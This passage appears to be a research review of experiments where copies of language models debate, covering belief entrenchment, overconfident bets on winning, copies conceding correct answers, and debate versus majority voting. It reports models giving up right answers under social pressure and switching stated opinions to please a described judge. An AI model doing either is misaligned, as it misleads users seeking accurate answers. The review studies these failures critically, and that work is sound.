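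The overall averages make the effect of the prompts look more consistent than it was. He and colleagues report averages of 0.082 for the prior-conforming prompt, 0.075 for no prompt and 0.072 for critical thinking, with overlapping confidence intervals. These figures are again close to the table's averages when minus signs are ignored. With the signs included, the averages are 0.064, 0.070 and 0.066, so the prior-conforming prompt, which was designed to entrench beliefs, has the lowest.

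A prompt warning the model to think critically didn't help in debates about papers, where the mean score was 0.165 with the warning and 0.123 without a prompt. Someone who wants to reduce entrenchment should test the warning on their own kind of question, because its effect on forecasting may not carry over.

### The link with accuracy

He and colleagues argue that entrenchment harms accuracy, because larger absolute Martingale Scores were associated with worse Brier scores. When models used chain of thought on forecasting questions, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for random guessing, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. The association remained after the researchers controlled for question set, method, model and prompt.

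Entrenchment is only one possible explanation for this association, because absolute values count a strong movement away from the first belief the same as entrenchment. Such movement gives a negative score, and entrenchment would not explain any poor forecasts in those cases. In the forecasting debates, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and DeepSeek V3's −0.093 in debates was the largest absolute score of any forecasting combination.

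Both measures also use the same belief ratings. If a model's forecasts carry no information about the outcome and half of the events happen, its expected Brier score is 0.25 + (*b* − 0.5)², where *b* is the stated probability. Any increase in confidence then makes the expected score worse. For example, moving from 0.6 to 0.7 raises it from 0.26 to 0.29. The harm would be real, but it would depend on the model knowing very little about the questions. If its first guesses were usually right but too cautious, the same movement would improve its forecasts.

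The prompts could have affected accuracy directly as well. A model told to leave out every opposing argument may miss important facts, which would make its forecasts worse whether or not its beliefs became more entrenched. Controlling for the prompt removes only its average effect, not the different effects it may have had on each model or question set.

The experiment shows an association, although He and colleagues write that they demonstrated causality in forecasting. A proper test would be to follow one of their own proposals and train a model to lower its Martingale Score, then see whether its Brier score also improves. Researchers would still need to check that the training hadn't simply made the model more likely to keep its first answer or give a probability of 50%.

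Reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the correct answer on average, but not under the prior-conforming prompt. So a chain of thought can strengthen a model's first belief and still improve its forecasts a little.

For paper decisions, the researchers found no demonstrable link between entrenchment and accuracy. They attribute this to noise in conference decisions, and cite an experiment at another machine-learning conference in which two committees' independent decisions had a correlation of only 0.58. A later post from an Anthropic fellowship programme, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, claims that confirmation bias predicts worse performance in both forecasting and academic review. The original paper's stated limitations don't support the claim about academic review.

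The post also compared several tests of how well models seek the truth, including consistency between answers and forecasting accuracy, and the results are a reason not to rely on a single measure. Training a model on one measure seldom improved another, and about half of the transfers had no benefit or made things worse. System prompts that improved forecasting did not tend to improve paper decisions. A lower Martingale Score is therefore a poor substitute for checking accuracy when the outcomes are known.

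### Whether the results hold for newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this comparison on newer models. The closest work is a study by Akke and colleagues in which models chose experiments. The models still overreacted when the researchers replaced all the chemical terms with unrelated words, and their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones. But the models never debated, so the study can't show whether a copy arguing the other side would improve their beliefs.

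Repeating the study would be cheap by the standards of the field, since the original used only commercial access to models and cost 1,500 dollars. A repetition would need new forecasting questions, and the researchers would need to publish the debate prompt, the number of observations in each condition and which side gave each speech. Others could then check whether the lower forecasting scores come from better use of the arguments or from the order of the speeches.

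## How confidence and opinions shift when copies argue

He and colleagues rated how likely an answer looked to someone reading the debate, so their scores don't measure what the debaters believed. Other researchers have asked debaters how likely they are to win, or checked whether they give up their answers. Another approach is to ask a copy that took no part in the debate for its opinion before and after it reads the debate.

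### Betting on a debate against a copy

In early 2025, Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether all G20 countries should have to join a single carbon trading market. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. After each speech, the debater bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet in private notes.

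In the self-debates, the prompt told both speakers that their opponent was an equally competent copy. One version added that each therefore had exactly a 50% chance of winning. The table shows the average bets for 60 debates per row.

| Opponent | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Debates where both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
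| A copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Stating the odds lowered the bets, but some models were still far from the opening average of 50.0%. Only o3-mini bet exactly 50% every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and Qwen Max 43%, offset by higher bets from other models. Some of the later rise could therefore come from these two models moving back toward 50%, but a full return to 50% would have raised the overall average by only about 2 of the 7 points.

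### Why both bets can't be right

Only one side can win a debate, so two debaters with the same information should give probabilities of winning that add up to 100%. If one puts its chance at 80%, the other should put its own at 20%.

The copies did not have quite the same information, though. In each round, they wrote their speeches at the same time, then placed their bets before seeing each other's speech. A debater had therefore read nothing by its opponent when it placed its opening bet, and only the opponent's opening and rebuttal when it placed its closing bet.

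Both sides can therefore be confident without either making a mistake. Suppose each copy is equally likely to write a strong or a weak speech, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and two equal speeches are equally likely to win. A copy that writes a strong speech should bet 75%, because it always wins against a weak speech and wins half the time against a strong one. In a quarter of debates, both copies write strong speeches and are right to bet 75%. In another quarter, both write weak speeches and should bet 25%. The average bet over all debates is still 50%.

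Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75% confident of winning. Their averages are better evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated bets from both sides must average 50% in every round, whatever each copy can see. This holds even if one side of a motion is easier to defend, since that side's higher chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

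The rise from 64.1% to 75.2% also breaks the martingale property, though a Martingale Score can miss a general rise like this.

### Expecting to win and believing the claim

A debater can expect to win without believing its claim is true, just as a lawyer can expect to win a case while doubting the client's innocence. Prasad and Nguyen didn't ask the debaters whether they agreed with their assigned sides, so two copies that both expected to win may have had the same opinion about carbon trading.

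The experiment also doesn't show that reading the opposing arguments made the debaters more confident. Each debater bet right after its own latest speech, before it saw any reply. Prasad and Nguyen chose this timing because real debaters have to judge their position before they get feedback. However, one more bet after the closing speeches would have shown whether confidence fell once the copies had read the whole debate.

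The speech instructions may also have contributed to the rise. The rebuttal template included a section headed "Why We Prevail", and the closing speech template called for an explanation of why any lost points didn't undermine the case. The debaters therefore wrote reasons for their own victory just before betting on it. A control in which a copy writes three speeches with no opponent would show how much of the rise comes from this.

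Average confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, when Prasad and Nguyen instead told debaters to consider explicitly why the opponent could win. It rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1 when they told each copy that its opponent, actually another copy, was a highly skilled debater. Human debaters are also somewhat overconfident. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, US college debaters put their chances of winning at about 65% on average.

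Two other experiments measured confidence in the answer itself. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 debated questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer against criticism did not become less confident, and one that switched to its opponent's answer usually became much more confident. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) used token probabilities to measure confidence in debates about moral decisions. By the end, the models gave a higher probability to the score they chose, whether or not they had changed it. If the models could see their earlier answers, some of this increase may have come from repeating them.

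Models seem to end a debate surer of whichever answer they finish with, even if they started with a different one. This suggests that the rise in confidence isn't limited to predictions about winning, although these debates didn't put two copies on fixed opposite sides.

### When a copy is free to concede

Debaters can also change their minds too readily. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, took problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly and had it discuss them with a second copy that started from a wrong solution. They told both copies to work out the correct answer together, so either could concede. They ran each problem twice, switching which copy spoke first, and counted a failure when the copies agreed on a wrong answer.

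On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT gave up its correct answer in 36.0% of conversations when it spoke first and 12.3% when it spoke second. On one set of logic problems, it did so less often when it spoke first (37.8%) than when it spoke second (63.2%).

Uncertainty about the original answer explains only a small part of why ChatGPT gives in. To estimate ChatGPT's confidence, Wang and colleagues sampled nine more solutions to each problem. ChatGPT gave in during at least one of the two conversations on 35.1% of the mathematics problems for which all nine were correct, compared with 41.6% of all the mathematics problems.

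Models newer than the now-obsolete ChatGPT of spring 2023 can still make this mistake. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives an example in which a Claude 4.5 model correctly named Mars as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus after hearing that most people disagreed. In another, GPT-5.1 abandoned a correct answer after simple questioning. These examples illustrate kinds of failure, so they don't show how common they are or whether the newest models still have them.

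A model's first answer can vary between runs, so *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) keeps each model's first answer fixed and applies different challenges to it. Any difference between the final replies should then come mainly from the challenge. The study covers 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

Experimenters should also count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, because conceding is often right. In *CRAwDAD*, debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with over 90% confidence. Wang and colleagues included only problems that ChatGPT had already solved, so their experiment could find harmful changes but not helpful ones.

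Wang and colleagues' copies, told to find the right answer together, often gave in, while Prasad and Nguyen's, told to win, grew more confident. The instructions probably explain much of this contrast, but the models and questions also differed. A proper test would use both instructions with the same model and questions.

### Arguing against an earlier opinion

A debater that chooses its own side doesn't necessarily argue for what it believes. In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. The models often abandoned their earlier opinions to suit a description of the judge. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

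Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often as lone advisers, while the two OpenAI models did so more often in debates. These switches don't show that the models' opinions changed, because Carro and colleagues had instructed them to convince the judge, which made choosing a side the judge might like a sensible strategy. The researchers also didn't ask for the models' opinions again after the debates.

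The description was also misleading, because only the debaters received it and the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective. The researchers could therefore compare arguments for and against the debaters' earlier opinions without telling the judge what to believe.

The advantage of defending an earlier opinion varied between models. In debates with alternating speeches, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were almost equally persuasive when both argued for their earlier opinions. Claude's overall rating was much lower because it did worse when arguing against its earlier opinion.

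Carro and colleagues see this advantage as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the opinions of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, could also explain it. In debates with simultaneous speeches, the judge considered each question 24 times and chose the same answer in 84.5% of cases on average, even though the debaters and arguments changed. The researchers conclude that its existing beliefs probably played a substantial part. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, the sides they favoured would have won more often even with equally good arguments.

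The ratings of individual arguments fit this explanation. GPT-5-chat, which was not told the models' opinions, preferred arguments that went against those opinions and rated them as better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that these arguments were more elaborate because defending something you don't believe takes more effort. They base this on research about lying in people, which they say may not apply to models. But if the weaker side in the debates often had the better arguments, the judge's verdicts must have depended on something other than their quality.

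This problem would be worse in a self-debate judged by another copy, because the judge would share the model's opinion from the start. A win for the side it already favored would be weak evidence of how well either debater argued. Recording the judge's opinion before each debate would help the experimenter see how often the arguments changed it.

### What a neutral copy thinks afterwards

In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) measured how a debate changes the opinion of a copy with no side to defend. This neutral copy rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, read a debate between two other copies, and then rated the statement again. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass, a political quiz. The researchers added some about misinformation and some that were nonsense, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

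In debates the researchers call fair, both sides argued normally. In those they call biased, the copy defending the neutral copy's opinion had to act as a poor debater. The table shows the average size of the change in rating and, for comparison, how much the rating changed when the researchers only reworded the statement. It weights the paper's six topics equally instead of using the published overall averages, which are identical to those for politics alone for every model except Jais and so may be wrong.

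| Model | Reworded statement | Fair debate | Debate with a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (small version) | 1.5 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Jais 13B | 0.9 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The table gives the size of the changes but not their direction. Rennard and colleagues found that fair debates often strengthened the neutral copy's first opinion, especially if it was moderate. In one example, the copy's agreement that same-sex couples should be able to adopt rose from 8 to 10. This resembles the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured on disputed opinions. However, fair debates sometimes reversed an opinion, mostly when it was strong.

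Debates with a weak defender usually changed the ratings more. For example, one copy's rating went from −8 to −2 for the claim that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit. The difference between the two kinds of debate was largest for Mistral Large, which suggests that it responded to the quality of the arguments. The small Llama model changed its rating by about 8 points whether or not its own side's defender was weak, so something other than the strength of the arguments must have moved it.

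The speaking order may have affected the results, because the side that agreed with the statement always spoke last. The researchers also reminded the neutral copy of its first rating before asking for the second, which may have kept some models close to their original answer. Rennard and colleagues interpret a small change as a sign of a strongly held bias, but a model that repeated its earlier number would produce the same result. The language also mattered, as fair debates about sexuality moved GPT-4 by 0.1 points in English and 4.8 in Arabic.

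Twenty people also rated 16 of the statements before and after reading debates written by GPT-4. Their opinions changed less than the models' on religion, race and the economy, but more on misinformation and nonsense. None of them changed their rating on abortion.

### Whose beliefs change

Self-debate can change a listener's beliefs, though not always for the better. In their later experiment with human judges, Carro and colleagues found that 20.7% of people in the main debate condition switched from the wrong answer to the right one, while 4.4% switched from right to wrong. With a single adviser, 20.0% switched to the right answer and 22.5% to the wrong one. Yet average confidence rose more with the adviser (from 57.4% to 73.4%) than with the debate (from 58.2% to 67.9%), so a rise in confidence is poor evidence that a listener has learned something.

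A speaker that is free to concede can also change its answer, for good or bad reasons. When a speaker has to defend an assigned side, it tends to become surer that it will win, but the experiments with bets and chosen sides don't show whether it comes to believe its own case. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing this by having two assistants take sides and try to persuade each other, then checking whether their beliefs changed. But each assistant both argues and listens, so the design can't separate the effect of defending a claim from the effect of reading the other side.

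To separate them, an experimenter could tell both copies that the debate is over and ask each for its own probability that the claim is true. If defending a side changes a speaker's belief, copies that argued for "yes" will give higher probabilities on average than copies that argued for "no". A third copy that only read the transcript would provide a baseline. Any change would last only as long as the debate stayed in the copy's input, because debating doesn't alter the model's parameters.

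## Correct answers from debate, voting and a single chain of thought

Copies of a model that argue with each other can become more confident in an answer without being right more often. To measure accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers. Most have used multi-agent debate, in which the copies can change their answers, because it produces an answer without a judge. The alternatives that use less compute are a direct answer, a single chain of thought, and a majority vote among copies that answer independently.

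### Early gains and an objection about cost

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate among copies of a model improved on a single copy's answers in mathematics and other reasoning tasks. But some of the improvement could come from having more answers to choose from.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) compared debate with a majority vote among the same number of answers, and the vote did better. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) found that debate did not reliably beat voting and other prompting methods, and that its results depended heavily on the settings. Both studies used models that are now obsolete. A vote among independent answers has still become the standard baseline for debate.

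### Five copies against a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of collecting several answers from the effect of discussing them. They took a majority vote on the first answers from five copies of a model, then let the copies debate and took another vote. They used two small models on seven tests covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two tests) and predicting which replies people prefer.

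In one form of debate, every copy read all the others' answers. In the sparse form, each copy read only some of them, and in the centralised form, one copy collected the answers and wrote the update. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 73.77% | 69.29% |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 70.50% | 67.61% |
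| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.30% | 69.90% |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.60% | 67.52% |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.51% | 60.94% |
| Centralised debate, 5 rounds | 66.72% | 56.70% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.91% | 72.42% |

The vote had the highest average for both models, though it needed only five answers and a full two-round debate needed 15. Choi and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that debate consistently beat a single copy. Including the three-round debates, six of the nine debate versions scored below a single answer with Qwen, and three of the nine did with Llama.

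Qwen's average depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate in the table scored 84%. The full debate of two rounds, which had the best overall average of the debates, scored 76% on arithmetic. On the other six tests, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote averaged 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led the best debate when arithmetic was excluded, 69.7% to 67.4%.

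A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a similar result on school mathematics. It scored 75.7% with a single answer, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with the best debate. Without the vote for comparison, the 18-point gain over a single answer would have seemed to come from debate itself.

### Debate against a single chain of thought

Li and colleagues used one model, Pangu-7B, to compare debate with a single chain of thought. They tested multi-agent debate and two-sided debate, with another copy as the judge. They also tested a procedure that takes less compute, in which a second copy criticised the first answer once and then revised it. In the table, only the second row used the model's own chain-of-thought mode.

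| Method | Hard arithmetic problems | School science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Single chain of thought | 65.9% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Multi-agent debate | 62.1% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| Two-sided debate | 48.4% | 82.5% | 78.7% |
| One critique and revision | 67.8% | 91.8% | 89.0% |

A single chain of thought clearly beat multi-agent debate on arithmetic and programming, and almost tied with it on science. Two-sided debate did worse than a direct answer on all three tests. When the first answer to an arithmetic problem is right, the opponent has to defend a wrong one, and a judge with the same abilities as the debaters may accept it. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar drop when Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself and the judge had all the information the debaters had.

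Combining the methods helped a little on the science questions, where multi-agent debate with chain-of-thought mode on reached 91.6%. One critique and revision without that mode did as well with far fewer tokens. Two-sided debate used the most tokens on average on these questions, and the longest debates used about 70,000.

Debate also did poorly against voting in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which tested two commercial models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. The paper compared a single answer, a vote among seven answers, and a two-round debate among three copies of a model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gemini scored 80.0% with a single answer, 86.4% with the vote and 74.8% after debate. The single answer used about 700 tokens per question, the vote about 5,200 and the debate about 11,800.

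Across three mathematics tests and both models, debate beat the vote only once. GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% with debate and 84.7% with the vote on a set of the hardest problems, but debate used two and a half times as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini did better on these problems than on MATH-500, which also includes easier ones, so something other than difficulty, such as the way the software extracted the answers, may have affected its scores.

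Yoa and colleagues propose consulting another copy only when the token probabilities in the model's answer suggest it is unsure. In their tests on MATH-500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when that probability was below 0.50. With this rule, Gemini scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per question. It answered only four more of the 500 questions correctly than the vote did, but used about a fifth as many tokens.

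### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi et al. explain their results with a mathematical model in which each copy has a weight for every possible answer. A copy gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the copy's total weight. After each round, the copy adds 1 to the weight of the answer it gave and does the same for the answer of each other copy it reads.

Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Each copy then has a belief of 3/5 = 0.6 in the right answer. In an average round, three copies give the right answer and two the wrong one, so the expected belief afterwards is

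(3 + 5 × 0.6) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

In a single debate, each copy's belief in the correct answer rises to 7/10 if four copies happen to be right and falls to 4/10 if only one is. Over many debates these changes cancel out. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds for any weights, as long as a copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition.

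A majority vote can still do better than a single copy. If the five copies answer independently, at least three of them are right with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

Voting works better when the copies answer independently, and debate makes their answers less independent. In this model, if the copies debate for one round before voting, the vote is right 66.7% of the time instead of 68.3%. If real copies argued until they all agreed, and each was still right 60% of the time on average, the group would be right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore remove the benefit of voting without making any copy less accurate.

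In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies hardly changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The copies may have merely been counting answers, but the average could also have stayed flat because good arguments on some questions offset bad ones on others.

Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most likely answer, even if its probability is below one half, but hurts when a wrong answer is more likely. With two possible answers and a belief of 0.4 in the right one, a vote among five copies is right only 32% of the time.

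In Choi and colleagues' theorem, the average belief in the correct answer is a martingale, so debate brings no expected gain in accuracy. This is different from a Martingale Score near zero, which means that belief updates don't depend on the prior.

For example, suppose "yes" is correct on two questions and a model gives it probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If debate changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the average belief in the correct answer is still 0.5, but each belief has moved further in its original direction and the Martingale Score is high. If debate instead raises both probabilities by 0.1, the model improves on both questions and the score is zero.

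### When debate strengthens the favourite

*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate made the answer a model already gave most often more common, whether it was right or wrong. The test used Fibonacci Nim, a game in which players take objects from a pile and may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The researchers could calculate the best move in each position. They estimated how likely a model was to choose each move from 20 sampled replies, before and after three rounds of debate. Every move that a model had chosen more than half the time became more common.

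Noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain this. With only 20 replies, some moves would pass 50% by luck, and their probabilities should tend to fall when measured again.

Oh and colleagues describe the change with an equation for two debating copies. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a move before the debate and *pₜ* its probability after *t* rounds:

*pₜ*₊₁ = *pₜ*² + 2*pₜ*(1 − *pₜ*)*p*₀

The first term is the chance that both copies already choose the move. The second is the chance that only one does, multiplied by the chance that this copy prevails, which the researchers set equal to the move's original popularity. Subtracting *pₜ* from both sides shows the change in one round:

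*pₜ*₊₁ − *pₜ* = *pₜ*(1 − *pₜ*)(2*p*₀ − 1)

The change is positive when *p*₀ is above one half and negative when it is below. A move that starts at 0.6 reaches about 0.74 after three rounds, while one that starts at 0.4 falls to about 0.26. The equation's average error against the measurements was −2.5%, although positive and negative errors could partly cancel in that average.

In the first round, the equation gives the same result as a majority vote among three independent answers. Like voting, this kind of debate therefore helps when the model's most likely answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

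It can also produce the flat averages that Choi and colleagues observed. Suppose a model's belief in the right answer is 0.6 on half the questions and 0.4 on the other half. After three rounds, the beliefs are about 0.74 and 0.26, and the average is still 0.5. Researchers would need to group the questions by the model's starting belief to tell this pattern from random changes that cancel out.

Oh and colleagues tried to improve the model's first answer and make the copies less alike. The model first restated the game and wrote a general strategy, and each copy then used a different prompt it had written for itself. They report a win rate 19 points higher than with ordinary debate. Some of this gain may come from a better single chain of thought, because restating the game and planning a strategy helped some models even without a debate. Across four games, GPT-4o-mini chose the best move 57%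 of the time with this preparation and 46% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, while GPT-4o scored 47% with both.

### When a right answer can win without a majority

Hu and colleagues, who proposed stopping debates when accuracy settles, proved that under certain conditions the final answer after a debate is more likely to be right than an initial majority vote. As Yoa et al. explain, the proof builds on Estornell and Liu's account of a latent concept, or underlying idea. It assumes that an answer depends only on this concept, so the question and the earlier discussion add nothing once the concept is known. It also assumes that at least one of the first answers fits the true concept better than any false one, and it requires some further technical conditions.

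Choi and colleagues' theorem assumes that every answer adds 1 to a weight, however good its reasoning, while Hu and colleagues' theorem allows a convincing answer to count for more than several weak ones.

Suppose a copy assigns equal probability to the right and wrong ideas. It reads two wrong answers, each twice as probable under the wrong idea as under the right one, and a right answer with a clear proof, ten times as probable under the right idea as under the wrong one. The odds in favour of the right idea become ½ × ½ × 10 = 2.5, a probability of about 0.71, even though a vote among the three answers would choose the wrong one.

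Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, measure how often debate has a chance to do this. They use the term "recoverable headroom" for the proportion of questions on which at least one copy's first answer is right but the majority is wrong. The difference in accuracy between debate and the initial vote is

*G* = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*.

Here *H* is the recoverable headroom, and *R* is the fraction of questions in that headroom that debate corrects. *N* is the proportion of questions with no correct first answer, and *I* is the fraction of those that debate still gets right. *V* is the proportion of questions that the vote got right, and *L* is the fraction of those that debate gets wrong.

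In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the majority vote is right on 70, only a minority of copies is right on 12, and no copy is right on 18. If debate corrects 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but changes 3 of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, it gets 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 more questions right than voting does. If it changed three more right answers to wrong ones, it would gain only one question.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had four copies of Qwen3-4B debate, after making small random changes to each copy's parameters. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of questions, but at least one debater had the right answer on 84.0%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. Debate had raised the vote's accuracy by four points out of a possible 11.7, and on the remaining questions the debaters had lost the right answer as they converged.

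They also compared ordinary debate with a vote among 20 answers on eight tests. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. These results seem to contradict those of Choi and colleagues, but most of debate's lead with Qwen came from one set of 60 moral reasoning questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead with Qwen was 0.8 points. The vote did better for both models on MATH500, the mathematics test that Yoa and colleagues also used.

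A separate test gives better evidence that copies respond to reasons. The researchers took explanations for right and wrong answers, removed the answers and matched the explanations for length. A copy favoured the right answer more strongly after reading the explanation for it than after reading the explanation for the wrong answer, and this held for both models on both sets of questions. A copy that only counted answers would not have shown this difference, because neither explanation stated an answer.

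Another comparison showed that debate improved accuracy beyond the effect of the final judging step. Judging the first answers raised average accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, but judging after three rounds of debate raised it to 78.5%. These debates also included groups of slightly altered copies, so identical copies might not gain as much.

### More varied answers and better use of confidence

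If the right answer has to be present at the start, sampling more answers before the debate might help. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, 2026) sampled ten answers and started the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

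The increase for Qwen looks surprisingly large, because its average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both figures cover the same questions, almost three quarters of the additional answers must have been correct.

Ordinary debate lost to a vote among five answers in 11 of 16 pairings of model and test. It did better on formal logic and graduate-level science for both models, which fits the researchers' finding that debate helps more on difficult tests. With the more varied starting answers, debate beat the vote in 11 of 16 pairings. However, debate started with ten answers to choose from and the vote had only five, so a vote among ten or more would have been a fairer baseline.

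The number of different first answers was also only weakly correlated with the gain from debate. Across more than 26,000 debates, the correlation was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, so variety explained less than 1% of the differences in gain. Even when the first answers include the right one, the copies still have to select it.

The same researchers had each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10, so that the others could give more weight to confident answers. The researchers prove that average belief in the right answer will rise during a debate if confident answers are more often right and the copies give them more weight. In the earlier example, suppose three copies give the right answer and two give the wrong one. If each right answer counts as 1.2 and each wrong answer as 0.8, a copy's weights become 6.6 and 3.6, and its belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to about 0.65.

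This condition is hard to meet because debaters tend to be overconfident. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models to state accurate confidence and to use the other copies' ratings. With this training and ordinary starting answers, debate beat the vote in 15 of 16 comparisons. But the vote used the untrained model's answers, so some of the improvement could come from training rather than from sharing confidence. A vote among independent answers from the trained model would test this.

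Choi et al. tried two simpler fixes that need no training. In one, a copy keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, a copy adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise writes a new one. With Qwen2.5-7B, these rules raised the average accuracy of a full two-round debate from about 73% to 76%. A plain vote was still slightly more accurate, at 76.9%, and used much less computation.

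To estimate how much debate could improve accuracy, they also ran a version in which any copy that reached the right answer had to keep it. Accuracy reached 82.9% after five rounds. Nobody could use this method without already knowing the answer, but it shows that copies often reach the right answer during a debate and then abandon it.

### Forecasting with identical and different models

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Three forecasters each gave a probability, read the others' probabilities and reasons, and then gave a new probability. The researchers compared the group's median forecast before and after this exchange.

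Some groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of these models. In half the conditions, all three forecasters received the same background information, and in the rest each received a different part of it. The table shows log loss, where lower is better.

| Group and information | Before exchange | After exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
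| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Identical models, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |
| Identical models, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |

Groups of different models improved by about 4%, while groups of identical copies became slightly worse. Only one of the four changes was statistically significant, and it would not have been after a standard correction for running four tests. The evidence that the two kinds of group differ is somewhat stronger. With the same information, their changes differed by 0.04, about two and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. With different information, the gap was only about one standard error.

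Identical copies did not benefit even when each had information the others lacked. An inability to combine useful facts would be a serious problem for self-debate, but this experiment can't show whether copies have it, because giving forecasters more of the information did not significantly improve their first forecasts either. The forecasters also had only one chance to respond, and none had to argue for an assigned outcome.

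Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested newer models in longer discussions. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite discussed each question for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. They estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast matches at the 2026 football World Cup. On all four tasks, averaging the groups' agreed answers gave smaller errors than averaging the models' independent answers.

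In the jar experiment, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale was 0.195 for the average of a group's three first estimates and 0.164 for the estimate the group agreed on. In another condition, the models saw each other's numbers but couldn't discuss them, which also improved their estimates, but less than discussion did. The discussion messages averaged only about seven words, so even very brief comments seem to have helped more than seeing the numbers alone.

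The researchers repeated the jar and paper-rating tasks with groups made up of copies of one model, and discussion did not help these groups. Discussion among different models had brought paper ratings closer to the conference's decisions. The lack of benefit among copies is especially relevant to He and colleagues' work, in which debates between copies produced the most entrenchment on paper decisions.

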